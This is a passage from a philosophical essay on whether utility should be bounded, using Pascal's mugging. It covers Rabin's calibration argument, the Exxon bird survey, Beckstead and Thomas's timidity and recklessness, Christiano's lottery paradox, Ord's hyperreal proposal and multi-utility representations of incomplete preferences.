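Losses lower her utility more as she gets poorer. Since she would refuse the bet if she were $100 poorer, losing a second $100 lowers her utility by at least one unit. From the third onwards, each $100 lowers it by at least as much as the previous $100 plus a tenth as much as the one before that, because a win of $110 would restore the previous $100 and $10 of the one before. The minimum reductions are 1, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.31 and so on, up to about 2.03 for the tenth $100. Losing $1,000 therefore lowers her utility by at least about 14.2 units, while no prize can raise it by more than 11.

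The conclusion depends less than it might seem on her refusing the small bet "however rich or poor" she is. If she would refuse it only when her wealth is between $900 below its present level and $11,000 above it, the same steps show that she must still refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $4.8 million.

Taken literally, the small refusal would mean that her utility for money has a very low upper limit. No fortune could add more than eleven times the utility she would lose by losing $100. But almost nobody who turns down the first bet would turn down the second, so Rabin concluded that expected utility theory is "an utterly implausible explanation" of people's caution about modest sums. He suspected that the cause was loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

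Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports a reply by the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who say the problem arises if utility depends on total wealth and disappears if it depends on income. If we measure payoffs as changes from a person's current wealth, her refusals at different levels of wealth show only that losing $100 is worse for her than gaining $110 is good. A kink in the utility function at zero would explain this. Beyond the kink, the function could be straight or could flatten, so on this view the refusals have no bearing on vast payoffs.

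In *Calibrating the Subjective*, Whitmeyer (2025) challenges a different assumption, that the person accepts the stated probabilities. He asks what an observer can infer when she refuses a bet, without knowing how likely she thinks she is to win. Her refusal implies only that she must also refuse bets that risk at least as much and offer no better ratio of gain to loss. Someone who won't risk $100 to gain $110 must also refuse to risk $1,000 to gain $1,100, but she could accept a bet that risks $1,000 to gain $1,200. She would do so if, for example, her utility were linear in money and she put her chance of winning at 47%. The $100 bet would then have an expected loss of $1.30, and the bet to gain $1,200 would have an expected gain of $34.

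Whitmeyer answers the objection that everybody knows the chance of heads by asking why a person's choices should be governed by the probabilities an experimenter gives her. That is a fair question, but a simple test is to let her choose which side of the coin to bet on. Someone with linear utility refuses the small bet only if she puts her chance of winning below about 47.6%, and she can't think this of both heads and tails. If she refuses both sides at every level of wealth, adding the inequalities for the two refusals cancels the probabilities and leaves Rabin's inequality. She must then refuse to risk $1,000 on at least one side, whatever the prize. So Whitmeyer's result removes Rabin's conclusion for people who would accept the small bet on the other side, and many who refuse it on one side presumably wouldn't.

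His point about inference does apply to the mugging. A person's refusal to hand over her wallet doesn't show whether she has a low upper limit on her utility or a much lower credence in the mugger's powers than Pascal has.

### The bird study

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to price the damage with contingent valuation surveys, and it hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to find out how accurate such surveys are. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people about ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl were dying. A proposed regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. The researchers asked for the most a household would pay each year, in higher prices, to prevent the deaths.

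The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in the number of birds that the netting would save each year: 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. The researchers assigned respondents to a version at random, aiming for 400 interviews with each. If people valued every bird equally and could afford to pay accordingly, a household willing to pay $10 for 2,000 birds would pay $1,000 for 200,000. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass what he thought was an easy test, but he recalled in the 2010 edition that the three groups gave "essentially the same answer". A companion experiment on oil spills produced similar results. In 1993 a panel convened by the US government's ocean agency said that surveys of this kind must show that answers respond to the size of the injury, a requirement now called the scope test.

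Suppose we take the answers at face value, so that saving 200,000 birds is worth at most 10% more than saving 2,000. In the limited-growth function, B can then be no higher than about 830 birds. A person with this function who had saved 2,000 birds would value saving the next 198,000 at most a tenth as much as saving the first 2,000. It is hard to believe that many respondents had this preference, and there are several other explanations for their answers.

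The survey's wording may partly explain why answers varied so little with the number of deaths. Respondents read that the deaths were "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl. The true proportions are 0.02%, 0.2% and 2.4%, but anyone relying on the phrases would have seen three small, similar numbers. The use of netting to protect the birds may also have mattered. In pretests, people often tried to estimate what a policy would cost, and covering a pond costs the same however many birds land in it. The researchers added a sentence in bold type to steer respondents back to the value of the birds, but it may not have worked for everyone.

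The most important criticism of the design is that each respondent saw only one number, whereas shoppers in a market can compare alternatives. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, pointed this out in 2010. Someone told only the figure of 20,000 birds has no obvious way to tell whether that is a lot. Boyle cites a study by Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato in which people who could compare several levels responded more strongly to scale. He also warns that surveys offering such comparisons may overstate what people would really pay by more than ordinary surveys do.

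Exxon's involvement is another reason to treat the results with care, since the company stood to gain if courts distrusted these surveys. Boyle writes that the team chose its questions "without any pressure or guidance from Exxon". But in the same volume, Desvousges says that the bird study answered a request for proposals that listed topics of interest to Exxon, and he thanks three Exxon staff for guidance on all aspects of the research. Exxon's involvement does not make the data wrong, and the questionnaires are printed in full for anyone who wants to repeat the study.

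### Error or flattening values

Even if some insensitivity to scale survives better survey design, some writers treat it as a mistake that people should correct. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects Yudkowsky's writing, offers a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. According to the essay, most people choose the certain 400, which it calls foolish because the gamble saves 450 lives on average and "Lives saved don't diminish in marginal utility". The essay adds that a majority prefers the gamble when the same options are described in terms of deaths, as either 100 people dying for certain or a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that all 500 do.

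People who switch in this way can't be following one utility function over outcomes, because the outcomes are the same in both descriptions. At least one of their answers must be a mistake, but the reversal doesn't show which. Someone who chose the certain 400 under both descriptions would be consistent, but her utility function would have to be more strongly curved than the square root of the number of lives, which still slightly favours the gamble, by 20.1 to 20. The essay's claim that she would also be wrong depends on its premise about marginal utility, which relies on a step Sen denied, from the equal worth of every life to neutrality about risk.

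On the other reading, the flatness is a fact about what people value. Cramer's ceiling on the utility of money is an early version. In the letter that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he reasoned that "men of good sense" value money by the use they can make of it, and that ten million coins already buy everything a sensible person wants.

This argument works well for money, which people want for the sake of other things, but it is much weaker for goods that people want for their own sake. The encyclopedia says it isn't clear why days in heaven should have diminishing marginal utility, and the same is true of Pascal's happy days. Saving a life isn't a means to something the rescuer already has enough of. Utility might flatten for other reasons in the case of birds. Someone who cares whether the region's waterfowl survive as a population could sensibly regard 2,000 and 200,000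 deaths among 8.5 million as equally unimportant, although she would then have little reason to pay for netting.

So we should show each respondent all three numbers of birds and let her revise her figures, to find out what people do when they can see that their answers are flat. If she multiplies what she would pay, her original answer was a poor measurement of her preferences. If she understands the comparison and leaves her figures alone, calling her answer an error requires an argument about what she ought to value. (The arguments of principle for an upper limit are a separate matter.) Even if her answer is an error, correcting it wouldn't justify a linear utility function. A limited-growth function with B at a trillion birds is almost perfectly sensitive to the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 birds, but it still has a ceiling.

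### Gambles with extreme odds

The St Petersburg game seems to offer more direct evidence, since its expected payoff comes from rare and enormous prizes, but low bids have several possible explanations. Daniel Bernoulli thought that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats, and the philosopher Ian Hacking remarked that few of us would pay even $25 to play. A player who bids $25 might have utility that stops rising at about $17 million, or he might have linear utility and believe that the bank can pay no more than that. A player who ignores any prize with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance would count only the first nine flips and bid $9.

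Using real money doesn't remove the ambiguity. An experimenter with $10,000 to give away can offer a game with an expected payoff of only about $14, because every larger prize must be capped at $10,000. If people bid $5 for it, we learn something about how they treat sums below $10,000 and moderately rare events. The experiment can't include the prizes that make the original game paradoxical, except as promises that the players have good reason to doubt.

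For more extreme gambles, philosophers appeal to intuitions about imagined cases. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one person for certain with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people on average, but will probably save nobody. If someone chooses the first, and we assume she maximises expected utility, then saving 1,000 people has less than 100 times the utility of saving one. Her choice is evidence that her utility function is curved, but not that it is bounded. The function could be the number of lives saved raised to the power of 0.6, which grows without limit.

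Christian Tarsney imagines a choice between a certain century of happy life and a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something far better. He thinks that our intuitions about such cases clearly count against recklessness, the willingness to give up any sure good for a tiny chance of some sufficiently vast one. Suppose that Pascal shares the intuition and would choose the certain century however good the alternative. If Pascal maximises expected utility, his utility function must have an upper limit, but that limit could be as high as 10¹⁰⁰ times the utility of the century. The mugger's promises have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so with a limit that high the mugger can easily make an offer that Pascal should accept.

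To keep his wallet, Pascal would have to refuse to trade one happy day for a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of any prize, however large. His intuition about a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance doesn't determine whether he would refuse this trade, unless he ignores both chances because they are so small. In that case, his refusals would reflect how he treats small probabilities, and his utility function could still have any shape.

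## Deciding whether utility has an upper limit

We can't tell from people's choices whether utility levels off or rises forever, so we have to ask which preferences about vast payoffs make sense. Beckstead and Thomas show that every answer has serious drawbacks.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

In their example, God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%, so after n trades she holds a ticket for 10ⁿ years that works with probability 0.999ⁿ. After 50,000 trades, her ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has only about a 2 × 10⁻²² chance of working, and she dies soon afterwards.

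Each trade seems clearly worth taking, but the whole series exchanges a certain year for almost certain death. If she approves of the whole series, and would do so for any sure payoff and any final probability, however small, she is reckless. If at some point she refuses to give up even 0.1% of her probability for any number of extra years, she is timid. Ignoring very small probabilities is one way of being timid. Her remaining option is to give up transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first.

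The argument doesn't depend on the devil's figures. If a theory is not timid, there is some fixed percentage, perhaps far smaller than 0.1%, by which she should always be willing to cut her probability in return for a large enough finite payoff. Repeating the trade eventually brings the probability below any positive level. With cuts of 0.1%, it takes 36,823 trades to get below 10⁻¹⁶, Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

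The percentage has to be fixed because shrinking cuts might never add up to much. Someone who accepts a cut of 0.1%, then 0.05%, then 0.025% and so on never refuses a trade, and her probability never falls below 99.8%. She is timid under Beckstead and Thomas's definition because, for any given percentage, eventually no payoff would persuade her to give up that much.

The limited-growth function gives an example of timidity. With B at 10⁶ days, or about 2,700 years, the dying woman takes five trades and holds a ticket with a 99.5% chance of giving her 100,000 years. She refuses the sixth because it would add almost nothing to the utility of the prize and would reduce its probability by 0.1%. If B were 10¹⁶ days, she would stop after fifteen trades.

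Beckstead and Thomas leave the defence of non-transitive preferences to others, chiefly the philosopher Larry Temkin. Such preferences have a practical drawback. If the woman prefers her first ticket to her last, the devil can charge her a small fee to swap back and then offer her the same trades again.

Yudkowsky described a similar series of trades in his 2009 post *The Lifespan Dilemma*. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a LessWrong post by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, calls the two arguments essentially identical. The dilemma is awkward for Yudkowsky because he had rejected an argument for bounded utility with the words "The utility function is not up for grabs" and said that he loved life without any upper limit. Someone with that attitude isn't timid about years of life. Yudkowsky can resist the mugger in his own thought experiment by doubting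 the threat, but this defence fails against the devil because the devil's tickets work exactly as often as he says.

### Gambles that are better than all their prizes

The main argument for an upper limit is that unbounded utility causes problems for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Menger's method of raising the prizes in the St Petersburg game gives the game infinite expected utility under any unbounded utility function. For Bernoulli's logarithmic function, the first four prizes could be e², e⁴, e⁸ and e¹⁶ dollars, or about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million.

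Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories have the same trouble even if they don't use expected utility. For any payoff, say one happy day, a reckless theory implies that there is a payoff so large that a ½ chance of it is better than one day for certain, another so large that a ¼ chance of it is better than the previous payoff for certain, another so large that a ⅛ chance of it is better than the one before, and so on. If utility is linear in days, the series can begin with 3, 13 and 105 days. These payoffs can be combined into a gamble that gives the first with probability ½, the second with probability ¼, the third with probability ⅛, and so on.

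This gamble is at least as good as a ⅛ chance of 105 days and nothing otherwise, because it never gives fewer days. That chance is better than 13 days for certain, so the gamble is too. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the gamble is better than each of its own prizes. Someone who had just won 105 days, or a googol of them, would trade them for another play. This conflicts with the principle, which seems hard to deny, that a prospect better than every possible outcome of a gamble is better than the gamble. The principle implies that this gamble is better than itself.

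Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conclude that no outcome could be worth exactly as much as the St Petersburg game. Any finite prize is worth less than the game, while something worth more than every finite prize, such as true love for a person who values it that highly, is worth more than the game because having it for certain is better than any result the game could produce.

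Recklessness about finite payoffs also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite lifespan is better than a century for certain, then the same chance of living forever must be better too. A reckless person will lose interest in any given finite prize once it becomes improbable enough, but she would lose interest in an infinite one only if she were certain it was impossible. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure, correctly, that infinite payoffs are impossible. If these people were infinity-obsessed, they would probably use nearly all their resources to look for an infinite payoff and very little to build a finite utopia.

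### A lottery that is better than itself

Christiano derives a contradiction from still weaker assumptions. He doesn't suppose that a person has a utility function, that she can compare every pair of lotteries, or even that her preferences are transitive. He uses only three properties:

- Antisymmetry: she never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded prizes: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. More exactly, she prefers an even chance of the next outcome, with nothing otherwise, to having the present one for certain.
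- Dominance: if we replace every part of a lottery with something she prefers, she prefers the new lottery, even when there are infinitely many parts.

Suppose the series is 1 happy day, 3 days, 9 days, 27 days and so on. Lottery L gives nothing with probability ½, 1 day with probability ¼, 3 days with probability ⅛, 9 days with probability 1/16, and so on.

Now we improve every outcome of L. Where L gives nothing, we give an even chance of 1 day. Where it gives 1 day, we give an even chance of 3 days, and where it gives 3 days, an even chance of 9. She prefers each replacement to what it replaces, so by Dominance she prefers the new lottery to L.

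But the new lottery has the same probabilities as L. Every replacement yields nothing half the time, so the total probability of nothing is ½. She can get 1 day only from the replacement for "nothing", with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and 3 days only from the replacement for "1 day", with probability ¼ × ½ = ⅛. The rest of the series works the same way. She therefore prefers L to L, which Antisymmetry forbids.

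A bound prevents this because the series of prizes ends. Under the limited-growth function with B at 10⁶ days, 693,147 days already have half the maximum utility, so nothing is twice as good.

Christiano calls rejecting unbounded prizes by far the easiest way out, though he concedes that it is odd to "reject" what may be a plain description of someone's preferences. Several of his commenters would rather limit the lotteries, allowing unbounded utility as long as very good outcomes are improbable enough. A commenter on another post describes someone who gains one Util for each planet in the universe and thinks the probability of exactly n planets is 2⁻ⁿ. Her utility has no upper limit, but her expected utility is 2.

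This works only for people with suitable beliefs. Christiano replied that his own beliefs about how many happy people there might be already seem to give a divergent expected value, as the St Petersburg game does. Hájek and Smithson pointed out that restricting the lotteries also requires giving zero credence to anyone's offer of such a game. Whether beliefs about vast payoffs should meet these conditions is a question about priors. The commenters have shown that a person can have unbounded utility without contradiction, as long as she never has to evaluate certain gambles.

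### What the axioms require

The economist Kenneth Arrow suggested in 1970 that a rational agent's utility should be bounded because a bound is needed to avoid the St Petersburg paradox. Whether the axioms of decision theory require a bound depends on which gambles they cover.

In 1954 Leonard Savage proposed axioms for a person's preferences among acts, and derived both probabilities and utilities from those preferences. An act can be any assignment of outcomes to possible states of the world. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that anyone who satisfies these axioms has bounded utility. One way to prove this is to suppose that a person's utility is unbounded and derive a contradiction by comparing a St Petersburg game with a copy whose first prize is slightly worse. The copy still has infinite expected utility, so it is better than every prize in the original. One of Savage's axioms then implies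 that the copy is at least as good as the original. Another implies that the copy is worse, because the games differ only in the prize for the first flip, and the copy's is worse.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't imply that utility has an upper limit if every gamble has finitely many outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the St Petersburg paradox says they do, but its argument shows only that no outcome can have infinite utility. Continuity rules out an outcome so good that any chance of it, however small, is better than $2 for certain. But every outcome can have finite utility without there being an upper limit. For example, someone who ranks finite gambles by the expected number of happy days satisfies all four axioms, and her utility has no upper limit. Continuity fails only when we add gambles like the St Petersburg game, because she would prefer any chance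 of playing it to any fixed number of happy days.

*Utility need not be bounded*, another LessWrong post, proposes revising Savage's axioms. Its author compares expected utility to the area under a curve. Some curves have no well-defined area, and mathematicians accept this instead of insisting that numbers must have an upper limit. The proposed axioms allow every preference that Savage's do, as well as some with unbounded utility, but exclude the wildest infinite games from the start. A commenter objects that some people do give positive credence to such games and would choose between them if asked. The author replies that those people can't satisfy Savage's axioms either.

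The author also reports that a couple of journals had rejected the paper, so its technical claims deserve some caution. But the same general point holds in the established theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, where utility can be unbounded because an agent chooses among the prospects that the world contains and can't construct new gambles at will. So appealing to "the axioms" settles the question only for someone who has an independent reason to want preferences over every gamble that Savage allows.

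The philosopher Vann McGee tried to supply a reason by showing how an agent with unbounded utility can lose for certain. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a recent post in defence of bounded utility, describes his argument. We can illustrate the idea with a coin that someone flips until it lands heads, and an endless series of bets:

- Bet 1 costs 1 Util if the first heads comes on flip 1, and wins 6 if it comes on flip 2.
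- Bet 2 costs 7 Utils if the first heads comes on flip 2, and wins 22 if it comes on flip 3.
- Bet 3 costs 23 Utils if the first heads comes on flip 3, and wins 62 if it comes on flip 4.

The possible loss on each later bet is one Util more than the previous bet's prize, and each prize is large enough to give the bet an expected utility of 1. For the first bet, this is −½ × 1 + ¼ × 6 = 1. An agent who maximises expected utility therefore accepts every bet in the series. But she ends up exactly 1 Util down whichever flip gives the first heads. If it is flip 3, for example, she wins 22 from the second bet and loses 23 on the third. An agent with bounded utility is safe from this loss, because the stakes soon exceed anything she could win or lose.

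McGee acknowledged that nobody can place infinitely many bets, but he thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on our having only finitely many choices. A commenter on the post compares the argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to be infinitely large or infinitely negative depending on how we group the terms. We don't conclude from this that there is a largest integer. The comparison is fair, and it suggests that an agent with unbounded utility needs a separate rule for infinite series of choices, but it doesn't show that she goes wrong in any finite series.

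### What an upper limit costs

A timid person might say that a slight fall in the probability of an enormous payoff is a serious loss in its own right. Beckstead and Thomas respond by describing a raffle with a 10% chance that a mechanism will save 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to improve the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance that it fails and saves only 999. Each further improvement keeps the failure rate at 1%, but the mechanism saves ten times as many lives when it works and one fewer when it fails. After 1,000 improvements, it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody.

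If the original raffle is at least as good as the last one on some theory, then on that theory at least one step between them is not an improvement. With a limited-growth function for lives and B set to one million, the sixth step is not an improvement. That step has a 9.9% chance of raising the number of people saved from 100 million to a billion, and its only downside is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one more person dies.

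A bound also produces strange choices at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ happy years would bring someone extremely close to her upper limit. She can take one of two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives her 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. She should choose the first, because the extra years add practically nothing to her utility and the extra hour of misery matters a little.

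The corresponding choice about suffering is worse. If the suffering of 10¹⁰ people for a year is close to the lower limit, an even chance of one enjoyable day for one person can outweigh an even chance that the number of victims will rise to 10⁸⁰. In Yudkowsky's mugging, the payoff is a number of deaths. A limit on the badness of deaths would protect the person being mugged from the stranger, but it would also make her nearly indifferent to some of the worst things that could happen.

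Another objection comes from an abstract for a talk at the Australian National University (ANU), which says that bounded utility conflicts with a principle called Ex Ante Pareto if the value of an outcome is the total well-being in it. The principle says that an option is better if it gives everyone a better prospect. Suppose each of a million people can have either 1 unit of well-being for certain, or 3 units if a single coin toss lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If expected well-being measures how good a prospect is for a person, everyone has a better prospect with the coin, at 1.5 units. If a planner applies the limited-growth function to the total, with B at a million units, the certain option has an expected utility of about 632,000 and the coin toss about 475,000, so the planner chooses the option that is worse for everyone. The function's curve causes this conflict, and an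 unbounded square-root function would also cause it. But any bounded function of the total must curve somewhere.

### Distant events and uncertain memories

If bounded utility depends on the total amount of some good, the value of a further benefit depends on how much of that good already exists. Beckstead and Thomas point out that lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty could then have only trivial value if enough good things had happened in other galaxies. Hayden Wilkinson makes a similar point in *In Defence of Fanaticism*, the best-known defence of recklessness. Philosophers call it the Egyptology objection, because a person who rejects recklessness may have to study the lives of ancient Egyptians before deciding whether to take a gamble today. Wilkinson adds that she may also have to accept judgements that she knows she would reject if she learned more about those distant events,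 whatever she learned.

Wilkinson agrees that it seems fanatical to prefer a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives to saving one life for certain, but he defends that preference because he thinks the alternatives are worse. His defence is persuasive about lives, since it is hard to see why a distant stranger's good fortune should make it less important to save someone here. It is less persuasive about one person's happy days, because someone who has already lived a million years might reasonably care less about one more.

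Even that person can have a problem if she isn't sure how long she has lived. Suppose Pascal remembers 30 million happy days, and his utility is the limited-growth function of his lifetime total, with B at 10⁶ days. One more day is now worth only e⁻³⁰ (about 10⁻¹³) Utils to him. A mugger tells him that these memories are false, that he has hardly lived at all, and that he can have 10 million real days for his wallet. Pascal gives the claim about his memories a credence of 10⁻¹². He thinks that if it is true, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the mugger will deliver, so his credence in the whole story is 10⁻¹⁶, as it was in Bostrom's dialogue.

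If the story is true, Pascal gains nearly 10⁶ Utils, so the offer has an expected utility of about 10⁻¹⁰. The wallet buys one happy day, which has an expected utility of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹², including the chance that his memories are false and the day is worth a full Util. The offer is worth about ninety times as much as the wallet, so Pascal should pay. His utility has a low upper limit, but a long and happy life has brought him so close to it that he can gain much more only if some improbable story about his past is true.

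Beckstead and Thomas give a moral version of this case. The people of a utopia have good historical records, but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation forged them to hide a terrible past. Even with bounded utility, it can be better to take a long shot, helping a few people only if the records were forged, than to help everyone alive if they are genuine.

One response is to ignore the past and count utility afresh at each choice. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* worries that this would lead people to make and reverse the same trades repeatedly. Someone who judges each purchase without regard to what she already has may buy a hundred lottery tickets for a penny each. Because her utility is bounded, she then values the bundle at less than a dollar and sells it for a dollar. She is back where she started and ready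 to buy the first ticket again.

### Where the limit would be

Anyone who accepts a bound also has to say roughly where it is. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues that a limit low enough to matter in practice looks like plain insensitivity to scale, while one far higher might as well not exist for practical purposes. The post's author answers that the limit lies well above anything they hope for humanity, but not wildly above it.

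The author believes in a limit mainly because of introspection. When they try to imagine an ideal world, each improvement seems to add less than the one before, as if they were approaching an optimum. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips would never have this experience, because she could always improve a world by adding more. Introspection is reasonable evidence about a person's own values, but weak evidence about amounts that nobody can picture. A reader suggests that the impression of a limit may come from people getting used to pleasures, and that it is less convincing for suffering.

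Being unable to locate the limit precisely is not in itself a reason to deny that it exists. Most people couldn't say how many grains make a heap. But Pascal's decision depends on whether the limit is above or below about 10¹⁶ days, so an analyst who says only that utility is bounded has not yet answered the mugger. (Someone who gives even a little credence to an unbounded theory has the further problem of how much weight to give it.)

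### Giving infinite gambles infinite values

Ord objects to adopting bounded utility to avoid infinite expectations, because it changes how we rank finite options in order to solve a problem with infinite ones. He thinks we should improve the arithmetic instead.

Ord's proposal uses the hyperreal numbers, which add infinite and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. We can represent each hyperreal number by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers and do arithmetic one position at a time. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. Doubling each entry gives 2ω, which is larger, and subtracting 1 from each gives ω − 1, which is smaller. Ord represents an infinite sum by the sequence of its running totals. So 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, whereas standard arithmetic gives infinity for both.

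Ord evaluates the St Petersburg game by going through the levels of utility in order and adding what each contributes to the expectation. Levels 2, 4, 8 and so on each contribute 1, and the levels between them contribute nothing. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, and the nth is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down. The game is therefore worth log₂ω, rounded down, which is infinite but less than a trillionth of ω. A one-half chance of playing is worth half as much, so Ord can rank it below playing for certain, whereas ordinary expected utility theory treats the two as equal.

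Some comparisons remain unsettled. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, so the sum is positive if the odd positions count and negative if the even ones do. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter determines which positions count, but there are many ultrafilters and nobody can fully specify one. Ord treats a comparison as true only if it holds for all of them, so he accepts that some gambles can't be compared.

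Adding up a game's expected utility level by level can fail to rank even simple games. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game gives one Util more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands, so it is obviously better. But if we count only prizes of up to 8 Utils, the St Petersburg prizes of 2, 4 and 8 contribute a total of 3, while the Petrograd prizes of 3 and 5 contribute only 2.75, because the next prize is 9. Petrograd is behind whenever the cutoff is 2, 4, 8 or a later power of two, and ahead at every whole number between them, so the method doesn't determine which game is worth more. Ord recognises a related fault when all the utilities in a game are doubled. He suggests adding up the contributions in order of probability instead, starting with the worst outcomes, which would put Petrograd ahead.

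Ord's approach has other drawbacks. Continuity fails, because any ordinary probability of a prize worth ω, however small, is better than the St Petersburg game. The game is also worth more than any prize it can award, so a person who gave up something worth log₂ω for a ticket would be certain to regret it. Ord's best guess is that we should abandon the principle that forbids this. He must also give up Christiano's Dominance for infinite mixtures, because it implies that lottery L is better than itself, which is impossible if L has a single value. Christiano had already warned that extending the number system doesn't remove his contradictions.

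*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) is an earlier proposal that uses a still larger number system, the surreal numbers. Chen and Rubio prove a version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in which utilities and probabilities can be surreal, and keep a form of continuity by allowing infinitely small probabilities. Their theory correctly ranks an even chance of an infinite prize with a consolation prize of 10,000 Utils above the same chance without one. But it covers only finitely many states of the world, so it doesn't yet apply to the St Petersburg game.

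Neither proposal helps Pascal with the mugger, because the mugger's offer is finite and has the same expected value in any of these number systems. Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical. He suspects that the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand, so that taking the gamble might be better but refusing it permissible. That could help someone whom a mugger asks to save strangers. But Pascal wants to know whether handing over his wallet is good for him, and he can't learn that from being permitted to make the worse choice.

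## Working with a set of utility functions

Pascal's answer to the mugger depends on whether his utility levels off above or below about 10¹⁶ days. If his utility is indeterminate in that range, choosing a limit would treat his preferences as more precise than they are. The alternative is to keep every utility function that fits the preferences he has and ask what those functions have in common.

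### Preferences with gaps

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) introduces Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves them in very different ways. She would happily give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. But when someone offers her four matchsticks for two marbles, she prefers neither making the trade nor keeping what she has.

Mira isn't indifferent either. If she were, a fifth matchstick would make her prefer the trade, since she would rather get five than four. But she still can't rank the improved trade against what she has. Preferences with gaps like this are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that some writers call two things incommensurable if nobody can say how much better one is, while others use the term only if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Mira's two options meet the second, stricter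 definition.

Pascal can rank any two guaranteed payoffs, because more happy days are always better for him. But he may lack a preference between some gambles, such as one happy day for sure and a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days.

### Ranking by unanimity

Completeness is one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" that assuming it was an appropriate idealisation. Robert Aumann gave the first systematic account of expected utility without it in 1962. He thought none of the axioms described real people accurately, but that only completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

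Aumann looked for a single utility function that gives gamble A a higher expected utility than gamble B whenever a person prefers A. But such a function also ranks gambles between which she has no preference, and we can't tell from the function which rankings reflect her preferences. Later theorists therefore used a set of functions. A is at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. If some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

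Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such a set exists for anyone who satisfies the other standard axioms, as long as the possible outcomes form a compact space. Lifespans from 0 to 30,000 days form a compact space, but lifespans with no upper limit don't, so the theorem doesn't cover a mugger who can promise any number of days.

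McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, proved a more general result that covers Pascal's case. They drop completeness and keep transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, which says that if replacing a fraction of B with A gives something better than C, however small the fraction, then B is at least as good as C. These axioms guarantee a set of utility functions if there are only countably many possible outcomes and each gamble involves finitely many of them. The outcomes in Pascal's case are whole numbers of days, which are countable. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, proved the same result in a different way and showed that it can fail for uncountably many outcomes. He also found a continuity condition under which every function in the set can be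 bounded.

Two different sets of utility functions represent the same preferences if we can generate the same functions from both by rescaling, adding constants, mixing and taking limits. Doubling one of the functions therefore doesn't change the ranking, so Pascal doesn't have to decide whether a Util on one function is worth a Util on another, as he would if he averaged the functions.

An analyst has to decide which functions belong in the set. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) starts from the trades that a person definitely favours and admits every function that agrees with them. With finitely many alternatives, this means checking a finite list of inequalities. Pascal's ordinary choices rule out only very low limits on his utility, so functions with high limits stay in his set. The functions can also belong to different people, such as the members of a committee, an example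 given in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (Rudloff and Ulus, 2020). A set can therefore represent disputed utilities as well as indeterminate ones.

### The mugger's offer on every function

Suppose Pascal's set contains the limited-growth function for every limit B of 10⁶ days or more. Under each function, the wallet is worth almost exactly 1, and the mugger's promise has an expected utility of 10⁻¹⁶ × B(1 − exp(−10¹⁸/B)).

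| Limit B, in days | Expected utility of the promise | Net value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | −1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | 0 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10 | 9 |
| 10¹⁸ | 63 | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 99.5 | 98.5 |
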